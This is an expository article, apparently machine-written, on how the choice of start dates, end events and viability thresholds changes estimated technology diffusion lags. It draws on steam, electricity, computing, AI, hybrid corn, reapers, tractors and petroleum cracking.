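# How Start Dates and Viability Thresholds Change Estimates of Technology Diffusion Lags

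## What a diffusion lag measures

A diffusion lag is the number of years between a technology's beginning and its wide use, or its effect on an economy. Economists quote such lags for steam power, electricity and computers, and forecasters now apply them to artificial intelligence. The lags depend heavily on the dates chosen, as estimates for steam show. In *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, Edquist and Henrekson (2006) asked how long the steam engine took to raise the rate of productivity growth in Britain. They used the same end point for each estimate, the faster productivity growth that began after 1850, but counted from different engines. The lag was about 140 years from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which was used mostly at mines, and 85 or 90 years from James Watt's more efficient engine of the 1760s (the paper's introduction and conclusion give different figures).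 From the high-pressure engine it was 20 to 40 years, no longer than for electricity or computing.

### Choosing the two dates

A diffusion lag is the date of an end event minus the date of a start event. From 1712 to 1850 is 138 years, hence "about 140". If the start date is 1765, when Watt developed his separate condenser, the lag is 85 years. If it is 1769, when he patented the condenser, the lag is 81 years, close to the lag of about 80 years after Watt that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts gives in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003).

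The lag also depends on the end date. According to most of the estimates that Edquist and Henrekson review, British productivity growth rose modestly around the beginning of the nineteenth century, about 90 years after Newcomen and a little over 35 after Watt. Edquist and Henrekson use a later end date because Crafts finds no substantial rise before the 1850s. Counting the modest rise instead would cut Watt's lag by more than half without changing the start date.

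The lags for electricity and computing also get longer when the start date is earlier. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, measures electricity's lag from 1830, when Michael Faraday generated a current, and gets nearly 100 years. Crafts measures it from the first commercial power stations and gets about 40. For AI, Daly starts with the research of the 1940s and 1950s. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, date the breakthrough to AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and the mass-market standard to ChatGPT in 2022. The table compares these start events, with the number of years for personal computers and AI calculated from the dates.

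| Technology | Start event | End event | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Faraday's current, 1830 | Faster US productivity growth, 1920s | nearly 100 |
| Electricity | First commercial power stations, about 1881 | Same | about 40 |
| Computing | Transistor, late 1940s | Faster US productivity growth, from 1995 | 40–50 |
| Computing | First mass-market personal computers, 1977 | Same | 18 |
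| Computing | IBM PC, 1981 | Same | 14 |
| AI | Dartmouth workshop that named the field, 1956 | Not yet reached | more than 70 |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | Not yet reached | more than 14 |
| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | Not yet reached | more than 4 |

An obvious remedy is stage matching, which means counting both technologies from the same kind of event. This helps, but the result still depends on which event is chosen. Newcomen's engine was a working commercial product, so it is more comparable to Edison's power station than to Faraday's experiment. Matching on first commercial use gives a lag of 140 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Matching on the first version fit for ordinary factories removes most of that gap.

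"Fit for ordinary factories" is a judgement about the viability threshold, which is the cost and performance at which a technology beats the existing method for a particular user and task. High-pressure steam crossed that threshold at different times in different parts of England. The engineer Arthur Woolf pioneered it early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive and tin mines had good reason to burn less of it. In textile mills, according to Crafts, it made economic sense only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Edquist and Henrekson don't give an exact date for the high-pressure engine, which matters for their shortest lag, twenty to forty years. Counting back from 1850 puts the start between 1810 and 1830, which fits Cornwall. Counting from the Lancashire boiler would make the lag less than a decade, unless the end event also moved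 later.

When the end event is use, someone also has to decide how much use is enough. The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, most often modelled as a logistic curve. Few people adopt in the early years. Adoption then speeds up as the product gets cheaper and better and as buyers' neighbours and competitors follow them, and it levels off once most of those who can benefit have it. An adoption threshold is a chosen height on this curve, often 10 or 50 percent, and the curve's shape is no reason to prefer one to the other. Esposito and Zhang count eight years from the Niagara transmission line of 1896 until electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power. Motors reached half only in the 1920s, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay on the work of the economic historian Paul David. From the same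 start date, the lag is therefore eight years at the 10 percent threshold and at least 24 at the 50 percent threshold.

A diffusion lag also depends on what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, finds that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, and it is 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. A 50 percent threshold would therefore count this last group as having adopted AI, even though most American firms were not yet using it.

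Counting people raises a different problem, because a technology can have wide reach (many people use it) but low intensity (they use it little). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* collects figures showing that 62 percent of respondents used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 16 percent of all respondents, used it every day.

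The measured lag also depends on the country. Edquist and Henrekson found that labour productivity growth rose significantly in the United States in the late 1990s, but not in Finland, France, Germany, Sweden or Britain. In their data, which run to the early 2000s, computing has a lag of 40 to 50 years in the United States and no completed lag in the other five countries. Statisticians call a lag censored when the end event has not happened yet, so that the lag is known only to exceed some number. Every AI lag in the table above is censored. Lags can also end with changes in different parts of an economy. Edquist and Henrekson's 140 years for steam ends with a change in the whole British economy, while their 40 to 50 years for electricity ends with a change in American manufacturing.

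### Three intervals in one number

A lag measured from invention to productivity growth combines three intervals with different causes. In the first, from invention to viability, engineers make the technology good and cheap enough for somebody to prefer it. In the second, from viability to wide use, users replace what they already own. In the third, from wide use to a measured effect, firms reorganise around the technology and the gains grow large enough to show up in national figures.

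In electricity's century-long lag, the first interval lasted about 50 years, from Faraday's discovery of the principle of the dynamo in 1831 to the opening of Edison's central stations in 1881. By Edquist and Henrekson's account, inventors needed more than forty years to make the dynamo commercially useful. The second interval lasted some 40 years, until motors and electric lighting passed the halfway mark in the 1920s. The third interval is hard to find. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, place the acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War and attribute it to a new kind of factory based on the dynamo. The effect more or less coincided with wide use, before the spread of electricity was complete.

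The split is different for a computer on an office worker's desk. About 30 years passed between the transistor and the first mass-market personal computers in 1977. By 1993, 16 years later, 46 percent of employed American adults used a computer at work, according to the census figures that Esposito and Zhang cite, and productivity growth picked up about two years after that. A bank with a mainframe would need different dates, because computers were viable for its purposes long before 1977.

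If a forecaster believes that AI already beats the existing method at some task, half of electricity's century-long lag is irrelevant to that task, because electricity took those years to reach the point the forecaster thinks AI has already reached. The remaining 40 years were partly due to factories that already had working equipment, which their owners could not profitably scrap. Whether AI faces a comparable obstacle is debatable, and the full 100-year figure doesn't help settle it.

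### Reading an effect in productivity data

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity is harder to picture: it is the part of output growth left over after subtracting what growth in labour and capital can explain. Crafts gives the standard calculation:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

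In a hypothetical economy, output grows 3 percent in a year while capital grows 4 percent and labour 1 percent. If capital earns 30 percent of income and labour 70 percent, capital explains 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour 0.7. The other 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity, which includes the effect of new methods, measurement error and anything else the economist failed to count.

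Growth accounting extends this sum by counting particular kinds of capital, such as steam engines or computers, separately. A new technology can then add to labour productivity in three ways: workers have more of the new equipment, the industry that makes the equipment becomes more efficient, and other industries find better ways of working. The weights explain much of the delay, because growth in equipment per worker counts only in proportion to the equipment's share of national income. If computers earn 1 percent of national income and the stock of computers per worker grows by 10 percent a year, the direct contribution to annual productivity growth is a tenth of a percentage point. Crafts estimates that steam engines were about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock in 1830, so a large national effect at that date would have been surprising.

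Crafts notes that the method estimates how much of the growth that occurred came from a technology. It doesn't estimate how much slower growth would have been without that technology, since investors would have put their money into something else. Gains in other industries are also hard to trace back to their source, and his steam estimates don't explicitly try to do so. A diffusion lag that ends when growth sped up can therefore end in a different decade from one that ends when the technology contributed a set number of percentage points to growth.

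Steam, electricity and computing dominate these studies because economists class them as general-purpose technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), lists three characteristics of such technologies: they spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The need for further inventions is one reason lags are long. Factories, for example, could do little with electric current until someone devised electric machine tools. Edquist and Henrekson point out that economists tend to identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight. The list of past ones therefore contains only successes, and their lags show how long transformation took where it occurred, but not how likely a new technology is to transform anything.

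### The same history, opposite forecasts

In Carollo and colleagues' view, AI appears to have all three characteristics. Its effect on aggregate productivity has so far been small. People use the historical lags to predict what will happen next, but they reach different conclusions.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, draws on the historical record and expects AI's productivity gains to arrive as "a series of small, cumulative changes". Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do but still expect "long and variable lags" before it raises growth. They consider 4 to 5 percent annual growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested AI could bring. Epoch AI's *After the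 ChatGPT Moment*, by contrast, finds that each generation of household technologies from electricity to the internet spread faster than the last, and that AI is spreading faster than most of them. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found a substantial lag for steam and electricity but not for computing. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers that AI's effects may be felt sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies if AI follows the pattern of computing.

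Even advocates of rapid diffusion cite the decades that passed before electricity raised productivity, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature. They take this delay to mean that the lack of an effect today is not evidence against a large one later.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because Epoch AI counts users while DeLong looks for productivity gains, and a technology can gain users quickly but raise productivity slowly. The rest comes from the choice of dates. If electricity's lag of nearly a century is counted from Daly's starting point in the 1940s and 1950s, AI's productivity surge would come around the 2040s. If the count starts at ChatGPT's release, the surge would come in 2062 with the 40-year lag that followed the first commercial power stations, or in 2036 with computing's 14-year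 lag from the IBM PC.

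## Economic models of when adoption becomes worthwhile

In the logistic curve, the usual model of S-shaped adoption, F is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

Adoption reaches half in year m, and r sets the speed. To find how long adoption takes to climb from one share to another, divide the share of adopters by the share of non-adopters and take the natural logarithm. That turns the curve into a straight line:

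ln(F / (1 − F)) = r(t − m)

The time from share a to share b is then the difference between the two logarithms, divided by r:

years from a to b = [ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(a / (1 − a))] / r

With r = 0.2 a year, adoption takes 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent (2 × ln 9 / 0.2) and 11 years to go from 10 to 50 percent. Going from 1 to 50 percent takes 23 years (ln 99 / 0.2). A forecaster who starts counting at 1 percent instead of 10 therefore gets roughly double the lag to 50 percent from the same data.

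The formula has no start date, because F never reaches zero. Fifty years before the midpoint of this curve, F is still about 0.005 percent, whether or not anyone has invented the technology yet. A lag from invention therefore needs a date from outside the curve, as in Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's cross-country model, and that date may have little to do with how fast the technology later spreads. For example, according to Stokey's *Technology diffusion* (2021), engineers invented diesel locomotives in 1912 and American railroads first used them in 1925. Diesels made up about 10 percent of American locomotives in 1945 and almost 90 percent by 1955, which is very fast, with an r of about 0.44. If they reached 50 percent around 1950, the lag to that point was 38 years from invention, 25 from first American use and 5 from the 10 percent mark.

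### Hybrid corn and the 10 percent rule

The first careful treatment of the start date was *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957), a Chicago dissertation on how American farmers adopted hybrid seed. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and they had to develop hybrids separately for each region because Iowa's, for example, were of little use in Alabama. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each of 31 states, with a ceiling because in some states farmers would never plant all their corn land with hybrids. The curve has no beginning, so he set the start date as the year in which farmers planted 10 percent of the ceiling acreage with hybrid seed. He took this as a sign that the seed had left the experimental stage and that farmers could buy it in commercial quantities.

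He also checked the rule against yield tests run by agricultural stations, which he used to find the first year in which hybrids clearly beat the older corn in each area. The two sets of dates ranked the areas in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), with the 10 percent date about two years later on average. He found that using 1 or 5 percent instead made little difference to his results, which were about why some areas came before others. But the choice does affect the length of a lag. On his fitted curves, starting at 1 percent instead of 10 would add more than two years in Iowa and nearly five in Alabama.

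The table shows how many years passed before hybrids reached half of their ceiling acreage, calculated from the same curves.

| Start event | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| George Shull's proposal to cross inbred lines, 1908 | 30 | 44 |
| Donald Jones's double cross, which made the seed affordable, 1918 | 20 | 34 |
| 10 percent of ceiling acreage, about 1936 in Iowa and 1948 in Alabama | 2 | 4 |

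If we count from 1918, Alabama was 14 years slower than Iowa to adopt hybrid corn, but 12 of those years came before the 10 percent mark. Good hybrids began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s, so Griliches thought it made no sense to blame southern farmers for that delay. Seed companies had gone first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn close together, because selling there was cheaper.

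One weakness of the rule is that it infers availability from adoption. If good seed was on sale for three years while farmers hesitated, the rule counts those years as a delay in supply. The yield tests reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. The slope also depends on the area fitted. David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that a single curve for the whole country would be much flatter than the curves for most states, because it would start with adoption in Iowa and end with adoption in the South. Reading its slope as a measure of farmers' willingness to adopt would make them seem slower than they were.

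### The reaper and the break-even farm

David's larger complaint is that Griliches never explained why a farmer would hold off once good seed was on sale. His own 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, offered an explanation that doesn't require anybody to be ignorant or slow. Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers started buying them in large numbers only in the mid-1850s, according to Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*. David's answer was that most farms were too small. A reaper costs the same whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, while the wages it saves grow with every acre, so there is a size at which it starts to pay:

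break-even acreage = yearly cost of the machine / harvest wages saved per acre

The break-even farm size falls when machines get cheaper or wages rise. In the Midwest, wages rose relative to reaper prices as railroad building drew workers away from the harvest.

Suppose a reaper costs $120 a year to own and saves $1 of wages per acre, so it pays on farms with at least 120 acres of grain. The median farm has 40 acres of grain, 10 percent have more than 69, and 10 percent have fewer than 23. Each year the cost of owning a reaper falls by 3 percent and wages rise by 2 percent, which lowers the break-even size by about 5 percent. Suppose also that every farmer buys a reaper as soon as it pays.

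| Year | Break-even acreage | Farms with a reaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1 percent |
| 11 | 69 | 10 percent |
| 22 | 40 | 50 percent |
| 33 | 23 | 90 percent |

Adoption takes decades even though every farmer adopts as soon as it is worthwhile. It also follows an exact logistic curve, which David shows happens whenever the break-even size falls at a steady rate and farm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale). The speed r is then the yearly rate of fall multiplied by a measure of how tightly farm sizes cluster around the median. In the example that measure is 4, so r = 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, the same as in the curve at the start of this section. If farm sizes were more spread out and the measure were 2, adoption would take 44 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, with the same machine prices and wages. Fast adoption may therefore only mean that the users are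 alike, and slow adoption isn't evidence of a poor technology.

The reaper's viability date in this example therefore depends on farm size. The reaper becomes more profitable than hand harvesting in year 0 for a 120-acre farm and in year 28 for a 30-acre farm. An economist who dates viability from the first profitable sale will find a 22-year lag before half of farms adopt, while one who dates it separately for each farm will find no lag.

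Alan Olmstead objected in the 1970s that farmers often shared reapers, so the relevant acreage was the total that one machine cut across all the farms using it. This is a serious problem for the model. In the example, three neighbours with 40 acres each could justify buying a reaper together in year 0, 22 years before any of them could justify buying one alone. Later evidence supports his objection. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers, and that markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping services sped up adoption.

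Olmstead also accused David of treating the reaper of 1833 as a finished machine. In David's later account of his study, though, the reaper needs a significant improvement first, which McCormick patented in 1845. The sales figures suggest that the early machines weren't ready. The McCormicks sold one reaper in the 1830s and had to take it back, and McCormick later admitted that the two he sold in 1840 were not very useful, as Rhodes recounts. By 1859 the family firm was selling more than 5,000 a year. The lag before the boom in sales is over 20 years if measured from Hussey's patent, but only about ten if measured from the improved machine of 1845.

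### Tractors and wages

Economists long puzzled over why tractors spread so slowly. Tractors reached American farms in 1910, but farmers bought few before 1920 and were still replacing horses in the 1950s. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri modelled this slow spread in a 2014 study, which Stokey reviews in detail. Their model has almost no frictions: farmers know what tractors can do, pay a competitive price for their services and choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. They don't have to learn from neighbours or pay to reorganise the farm. Given actual prices and wages over the period, the model reproduces the rise of tractors and the decline of horses between 1910 and 1960 quite well.

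Tractor quality and farm wages both affect when adoption becomes worthwhile. Later tractors lasted longer and did more, so Manuelli and Seshadri estimated the price of a unit of tractor services rather than of a tractor. That price fell most sharply before 1920, when hardly anyone was buying tractors. Because tractors save labour, their value also depended on farm wages, which were roughly flat until the mid-1930s and then climbed steeply until the end of the Second World War. During the years of fastest adoption, from 1935 to 1948, tractor quality improved only a little and prices barely changed, so rising wages drove most of the adoption. A lag estimate based only on tractor price and quality would start around 1920, about 15 years before the wage increases that made tractors worth buying for many farmers. Early tractors also couldn't drive through a field of growing corn without crushing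 it, so they wouldn't have been worth buying for that job at any price.

A good fit doesn't prove that farmers faced no frictions. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated how easily tractors substitute for horses from the same record of prices and quantities, and a model with some learning might fit as well. The study does show that adoption can proceed gradually over fifty years without any delay by farmers.

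### Why a buyer may wait

Even a buyer who would profit from a machine today may do better to wait. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in 1976: if buyers expect a technology to improve quickly, they have good reason to put off buying it, and rapid progress can therefore slow adoption down. David gives the condition for buying a durable machine whose price is falling:

yearly gain from the machine ≥ interest on its price + expected fall in its price over the year

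Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and never wears out, and interest is 5 percent. If the price is stable, anyone who would gain more than $50 a year from the machine should buy it. If the price is falling by 10 percent a year, the required gain is $150, because a buyer who waits a year saves $50 in interest and $100 on the price. Someone who would gain $60 a year should wait about nine years, until the machine costs $400. In present value, buying now is worth $200 to him and waiting is worth about $500. The machine was viable from the start by the usual definition, because it beat his existing method, but he still had reason to wait about nine years.

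Stokey finds the same effect in a model of adoption across countries. High wages bring adoption forward, while a faster fall in equipment prices, from the same starting price, delays it. But makers often improve a machine by building and selling it, so if every buyer waits for the better version, it may come late or never. In David and Trond Olsen's model, adoption can stop before it reaches some users. It can also fail to start, even where it could have sustained itself once the number of users and the price of the machine had reached a critical point.

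Waiting makes much less sense for things people buy often. A farmer who buys seed every spring can plant this year's hybrid and switch to a better one next year.

### Delay after the technology pays

Other economists think that many users really are late. Edwin Mansfield, who studied industrial innovations in the early 1960s, assumed that firms learn about a new method from firms that already use it. If P is the share of adopters, a chance meeting between an adopter and a non-adopter is most likely when P is a half, and adoption grows in proportion to such meetings:

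dP/dt = nP(1 − P)

The solution is again a logistic curve, with n in place of r. In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) call models of this kind epidemic models. Models like the one for the reaper, in which users differ in how much they would gain, are known as probit models. As David says, the two are "observationally equivalent" when only the total adoption curve is available.

Mansfield collected data on twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads. According to Stokey's summary, the time for half of the larger firms to adopt ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Innovations spread faster if they were more profitable and more slowly if they cost more relative to a firm's assets. This fits the view that innovations spread by persuasion, since firms notice a large gain sooner than a small one. But David suspects that Mansfield's measures partly reflected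 firm size, in which case Mansfield's results would support the threshold model instead.

The behavior of individual farmers is better evidence of learning. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that almost no Iowa farmer planted hybrids on all his corn land the first time he tried them, and most began with a small part of it. A farmer can buy seed in any quantity, unlike a reaper, so one who was sure that hybrids were better could have planted them on all his corn land at once. Griliches thought that farmers needed time to become convinced.

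Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, argues that hybrid corn wasn't clearly profitable in the years when Iowa's farmers first adopted it. Griliches had estimated its yield advantage at 15 to 20 percent, but in the Iowa trials of 1926 to 1933 it averaged 9.3 percent. That meant less than four extra bushels an acre for a typical farmer and perhaps six for a very good one. Hybrid seed cost about $3 per acre, so at the Depression price of 32 cents a bushel, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to cover it.

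On these figures, cautious farmers were right not to buy the seed, so the question is why others bought it. Sutch credits salesmen who gave it away in return for half of the extra crop, and promotion by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. Hybrids then did far better than the old corn in the droughts of 1934 and 1936, and improved hybrids followed. But Sutch's break-even figure depends on the price of corn. It would be five bushels at 60 cents and under four at the 80 cents of the late 1920s. His case that the seed was unprofitable is therefore strong for the worst years of the Depression but weaker for years when prices had recovered. The date the seed became viable depended on corn prices as well as on breeders' improvements.

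Delay can also occur between adoption and a measured gain. Some of it is just arithmetic and arises even if every user gains the full benefit on the first day. David calculates how output per worker grows as a better technique gradually replaces an old one. If the new technique doubles output per worker and its share of production follows the curve with r = 0.2, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth when its share is 1 percent, and 0.9 points when its share is 10 percent. The contribution peaks at 3.4 points when the share is almost 60 percent, nearly 25 years after the share was 1 percent.

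In their work on the "productivity J-curve", Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give another reason to expect an early dip. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to retrain people, redesign procedures and adapt software. This takes working time, but national accounts leave out much of what it produces. A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year. It buys a new system and assigns ten of them to redesign the work for three years, during which sales are $9 million a year. Then all 100 return to production and make $11.5 million a year. Recorded productivity would fall 10 percent and then rise 28 percent. If the redesign were counted as an investment worth $1 million a year, productivity would not fall at all, and the later rise would be 15 percent. The J shape comes from what the accounts leave out, and the recorded gain arrives three years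 after adoption.

How far this contradicts the threshold model depends on which costs are included in the price. If a firm adds the cost of the redesign to the cost of the system, the technology becomes viable for it only when the gains cover both, and the delay then comes before viability instead of after it. David notes that corn growers might likewise have needed fertiliser tanks, new wells and better weed control to get the full benefit of hybrids. When rural sociologists told Griliches that he had neglected how well the seed fitted existing farm practices, he replied that a poor fit was itself a cost and so already part of profitability. That is a fair answer, but if profitability includes every obstacle, no user can ever be late, and the claim that people adopt a technology when it is profitable becomes true by definition.

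### Data that could separate the explanations

To test that claim, an economist has to estimate each user's break-even date without using the adoption date. This requires records of the machine's performance and full price in each year, including installation and training, and of each user's scale and wages. Economists could use the same kinds of records to determine when AI became viable for a given task in a given firm. If users adopt within a year or two of their own break-even dates, the threshold model is enough to explain the timing. If similar firms with similar costs adopt ten years apart, something else is delaying the later adopters.

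If learning drives adoption, firms should adopt soon after others they are in contact with. But neighbouring farms also share soil, wages and machinery dealers, which could lead them to adopt at similar times even without learning from each other. A cleaner test is a change in information without a change in price, such as a field demonstration in one county but not in the next. To test the role of cost, researchers could study a subsidy or a jump in local wages among people who already know the technology well. If they respond at once, cost was the obstacle. Comparing buyers with renters would help test Rosenberg's argument, because renters have no reason to worry that the price will be lower next year.

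Testing the J-curve requires accounts from individual firms for several years before and after adoption, with spending on training and redesign listed separately. Firms that spend more on these should show a deeper dip at first and a larger gain later. The records should cover both whether each firm has adopted the technology and how intensively it uses it, because Comin and Mestieri point out that traditional measures count a firm as an adopter even if only one of its workers uses the new method.

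Stokey found good records of this kind for only a few American innovations, and the diesel locomotive isn't among them. Diesels used less fuel, ran faster and needed less maintenance than steam engines from the beginning, yet railroads bought few of them for twenty years. She suggests that the large initial investment deterred railroads during the Depression and the war, and that rising wages later led them to buy. Without figures on investment and fuel costs, though, she can't say whether the railroads were too slow or were right to wait.

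## Chronologies of inventions and first sales

Few technologies have records that show when each user should have adopted them. Dates of patents and first sales are much easier to find, so many researchers have averaged the gaps between those instead. Most of these studies stop at first commercial use, so they cover roughly the interval from invention to viability.

### From invention to first commercial use

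An early example is Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*. He studied nine processes for cracking petroleum, which means splitting the heavy molecules in crude oil into lighter ones that refiners can sell as gasoline. For each process he looked for the one or two inventions that first contained the general idea, and counted the years until a commercial plant opened. He gives an average of 12.8 years for the nine processes, or 11.0 if both inventions count where he found two. (The intervals in his own table average 12.1 and 10.5.)

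Enos called his choice of inventions "quite arbitrary", and that choice greatly affects the estimated lags. The first of the nine processes, named after the refinery manager William Burton, went into operation in 1913. Two English chemists had patented cracking under pressure in 1889, and around 1910 Burton added the idea of cracking only gas-oil, a narrow part of the crude. The table shows three processes for which Enos describes both an earlier and a later start date.

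| Process | Start event | First commercial plant | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton | Patent on cracking under pressure, 1889 | 1913 | 24 |
| Burton | Cracking of gas-oil only, 1910 | 1913 | 3 |
| Dubbs | Jesse Dubbs's continuous process, 1909 | 1922 | 13 |
| Dubbs | Carbon Dubbs's recirculation of uncracked oil, 1919 | 1922 | 3 |
| Fluid | Patent application for a bed of fluidised powder, 1929 | 1942 | 13 |
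| Fluid | New application that applied it to cracking, 1936 | 1942 | 6 |

Using the later date in all three cases would cut the average for the nine processes from 12.1 years to 7.9.

Some of the intervals may not measure development. Enos gives Standard Oil of New Jersey's Tube and Tank process a lag of 13 years, counting from 1909, when the chemist Carleton Ellis applied for patents on continuous cracking. But the company bought those patents to protect a process it had already largely developed, so its engineers may not have needed Ellis's idea.

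For comparison, Enos collected 35 inventions from other industries, chosen because their dates were easy to find. The average gap was 13.6 years, but the median, calculated from his table, was only 8. Three products account for almost 40 percent of the sample's combined gap: the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyro-compass (56) and the cotton picker (53). Without them the average would be 9. Enos meant to date each invention from its earliest conception "in substantially its commercial form". His 1852 date for the gyro-compass is hard to reconcile with that rule, because Léon Foucault built his gyroscope that year to demonstrate that the Earth turns.

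First commercial use is also an early endpoint for measuring the lag. In Enos's account, the improvements that refiners made to the cracking processes after the first plants opened mattered as much as the original innovations, whether measured by costs, resources saved or output. Enos chose the nine processes because they were all very successful. His average is therefore the time that successful inventions took to reach a first plant, and does not measure how many inventions never reached one.

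Haustein and Neuwirth (1982), in *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents*, compiled a longer list than Enos's, with dates for 182 inventions. They found an average of 30.2 years from invention to innovation, more than twice Enos's figure. They dated invention from the first major patent application "or other sources", and innovation from first production or sale, definitions that seem similar to Enos's. The lags on their list vary widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years. The accounting machine, for example, has a lag of 72 years, and conveyor-belt production has a lag of seven. With so much variation, the average depends heavily on who compiled the list. A forecaster could take 8, 14 or 30 years as the historical lag from invention to market using these two studies alone. Comin and Hobijn's cross-country estimates share some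 of this problem because they start from invention dates.

### Mensch's clusters

The German economist Gerhard Mensch had already compiled 90 of those 182 cases. In *Stalemate in Technology*, published in German in 1975, he argued that the wait between invention and innovation depends on the state of the economy. He found that inventions were spread fairly randomly over time, while "basic innovations", the kind that start new industries, clustered in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. His explanation was that businesses neglect new inventions while existing products still make good money, and take them up once profits fall. If he was right, the wait would be longer for an invention made at the start of a boom than for one made just before a slump, for reasons unrelated to the technology.

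John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete challenged Mensch's list in 1981. Kleinknecht recounts in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987) that they questioned whether Mensch's source was representative, how he had selected innovations from it and which years he had given them. The source was a 1958 book on invention by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. Silverberg writes in *Long Waves* (2003) that Jewkes and his co-authors never meant their cases to be a representative sample and were more interested in inventions than in when products reached the market.

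Enos took 23 of his 35 cases from the same book, and his list shows that changing two dates can move a cluster. By his dates, seven of the 35 products came into commercial use in the 1930s and ten in the 1940s. He dates television to 1941, with Westinghouse, and Hans von Ohain's turbojet to 1944, with Junkers. But the BBC began regular television broadcasts in 1936, and an aircraft flew with von Ohain's engine in 1939. Using those years would give the 1930s nine innovations and the 1940s eight, shifting the peak from the decade of the war to the decade of the Depression. The turbojet change is open to objection because a test flight isn't a sale. It is harder to dismiss the television change, which only requires looking at Britain instead of the United States.

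Kleinknecht agreed with the critics that Mensch had missed many innovations from the early years of economic upswings. Including them turned the narrow clusters in the depressions into broad waves. In Haustein and Neuwirth's data, for instance, basic innovations averaged 0.9 a year from 1861 to 1881, 1.8 until 1901, 0.8 until 1927 and 1.4 until 1962. Kleinknecht also combined three lists, giving more weight to innovations that appeared in more than one. Two of the lists, compiled independently, overlapped only modestly.

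Even where compilers agreed on an innovation, they often gave it different years. Kleinknecht mentions that one list uses the first commercially successful steamship and another uses the first steamship crossing of the Atlantic. If these refer to Robert Fulton's boat of 1807 and the crossings of 1838, the two dates are 31 years apart. This case is extreme, since he found that most differences were only a few years. Differences of a few years matter little for waves that last decades but a great deal for a lag of eight years.

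Silverberg also objected to the statistics. Even if innovations arrive independently and at a steady average rate, some decades will have more than others by chance, and a researcher who sets the boundaries between periods after seeing the data can easily mistake such a run for a wave. *Breaking the waves*, a paper by Silverberg and Bart Verspagen, tested a combined list with this problem in mind, using the earliest year wherever the original lists disagreed. The yearly counts varied more than chance alone would produce, but the clusters came at no regular interval. This result supports only the weakest version of Mensch's idea and gives little support to the view that depressions bring inventions to market.

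Innovations may still be linked to growth much later. Haustein and Neuwirth found that world industrial production followed their index of innovations with a lag of 21 years, although the association was weak (0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1). In a model by Silverberg and Doris Lehnert, innovation is unrelated to productivity growth in the same years but predicts it well 20 to 30 years ahead, because new equipment takes that long to spread. Ayres (1989), in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, describes a similar view, associated with Freeman, that some periods of fast growth depended on technologies that firms had tentatively introduced much earlier and that needed a long time to mature. If so, even an accurate date of first sale is a poor guide to when a technology will affect the economy.

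### From first sale to takeoff

Sales of a new kind of product are often low for years and then rise abruptly. Marketing researchers call the year of that rise the takeoff and use it to divide the years after first sale. It's usually easy to see in sales figures. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis (1997) studied takeoff in 31 kinds of consumer durables, such as household appliances. Products launched before the Second World War took an average of 18 years from launch to takeoff, compared with six years for those launched after the war.

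In Golder and Tellis's data, only about 1.7 percent of households owned a product at takeoff. On the logistic curve from the previous section, with r = 0.2, a product that has reached 1.7 percent of its potential users still needs 20 years to reach half of them. A product with a six-year lag to takeoff can therefore have a 26-year lag to majority use.

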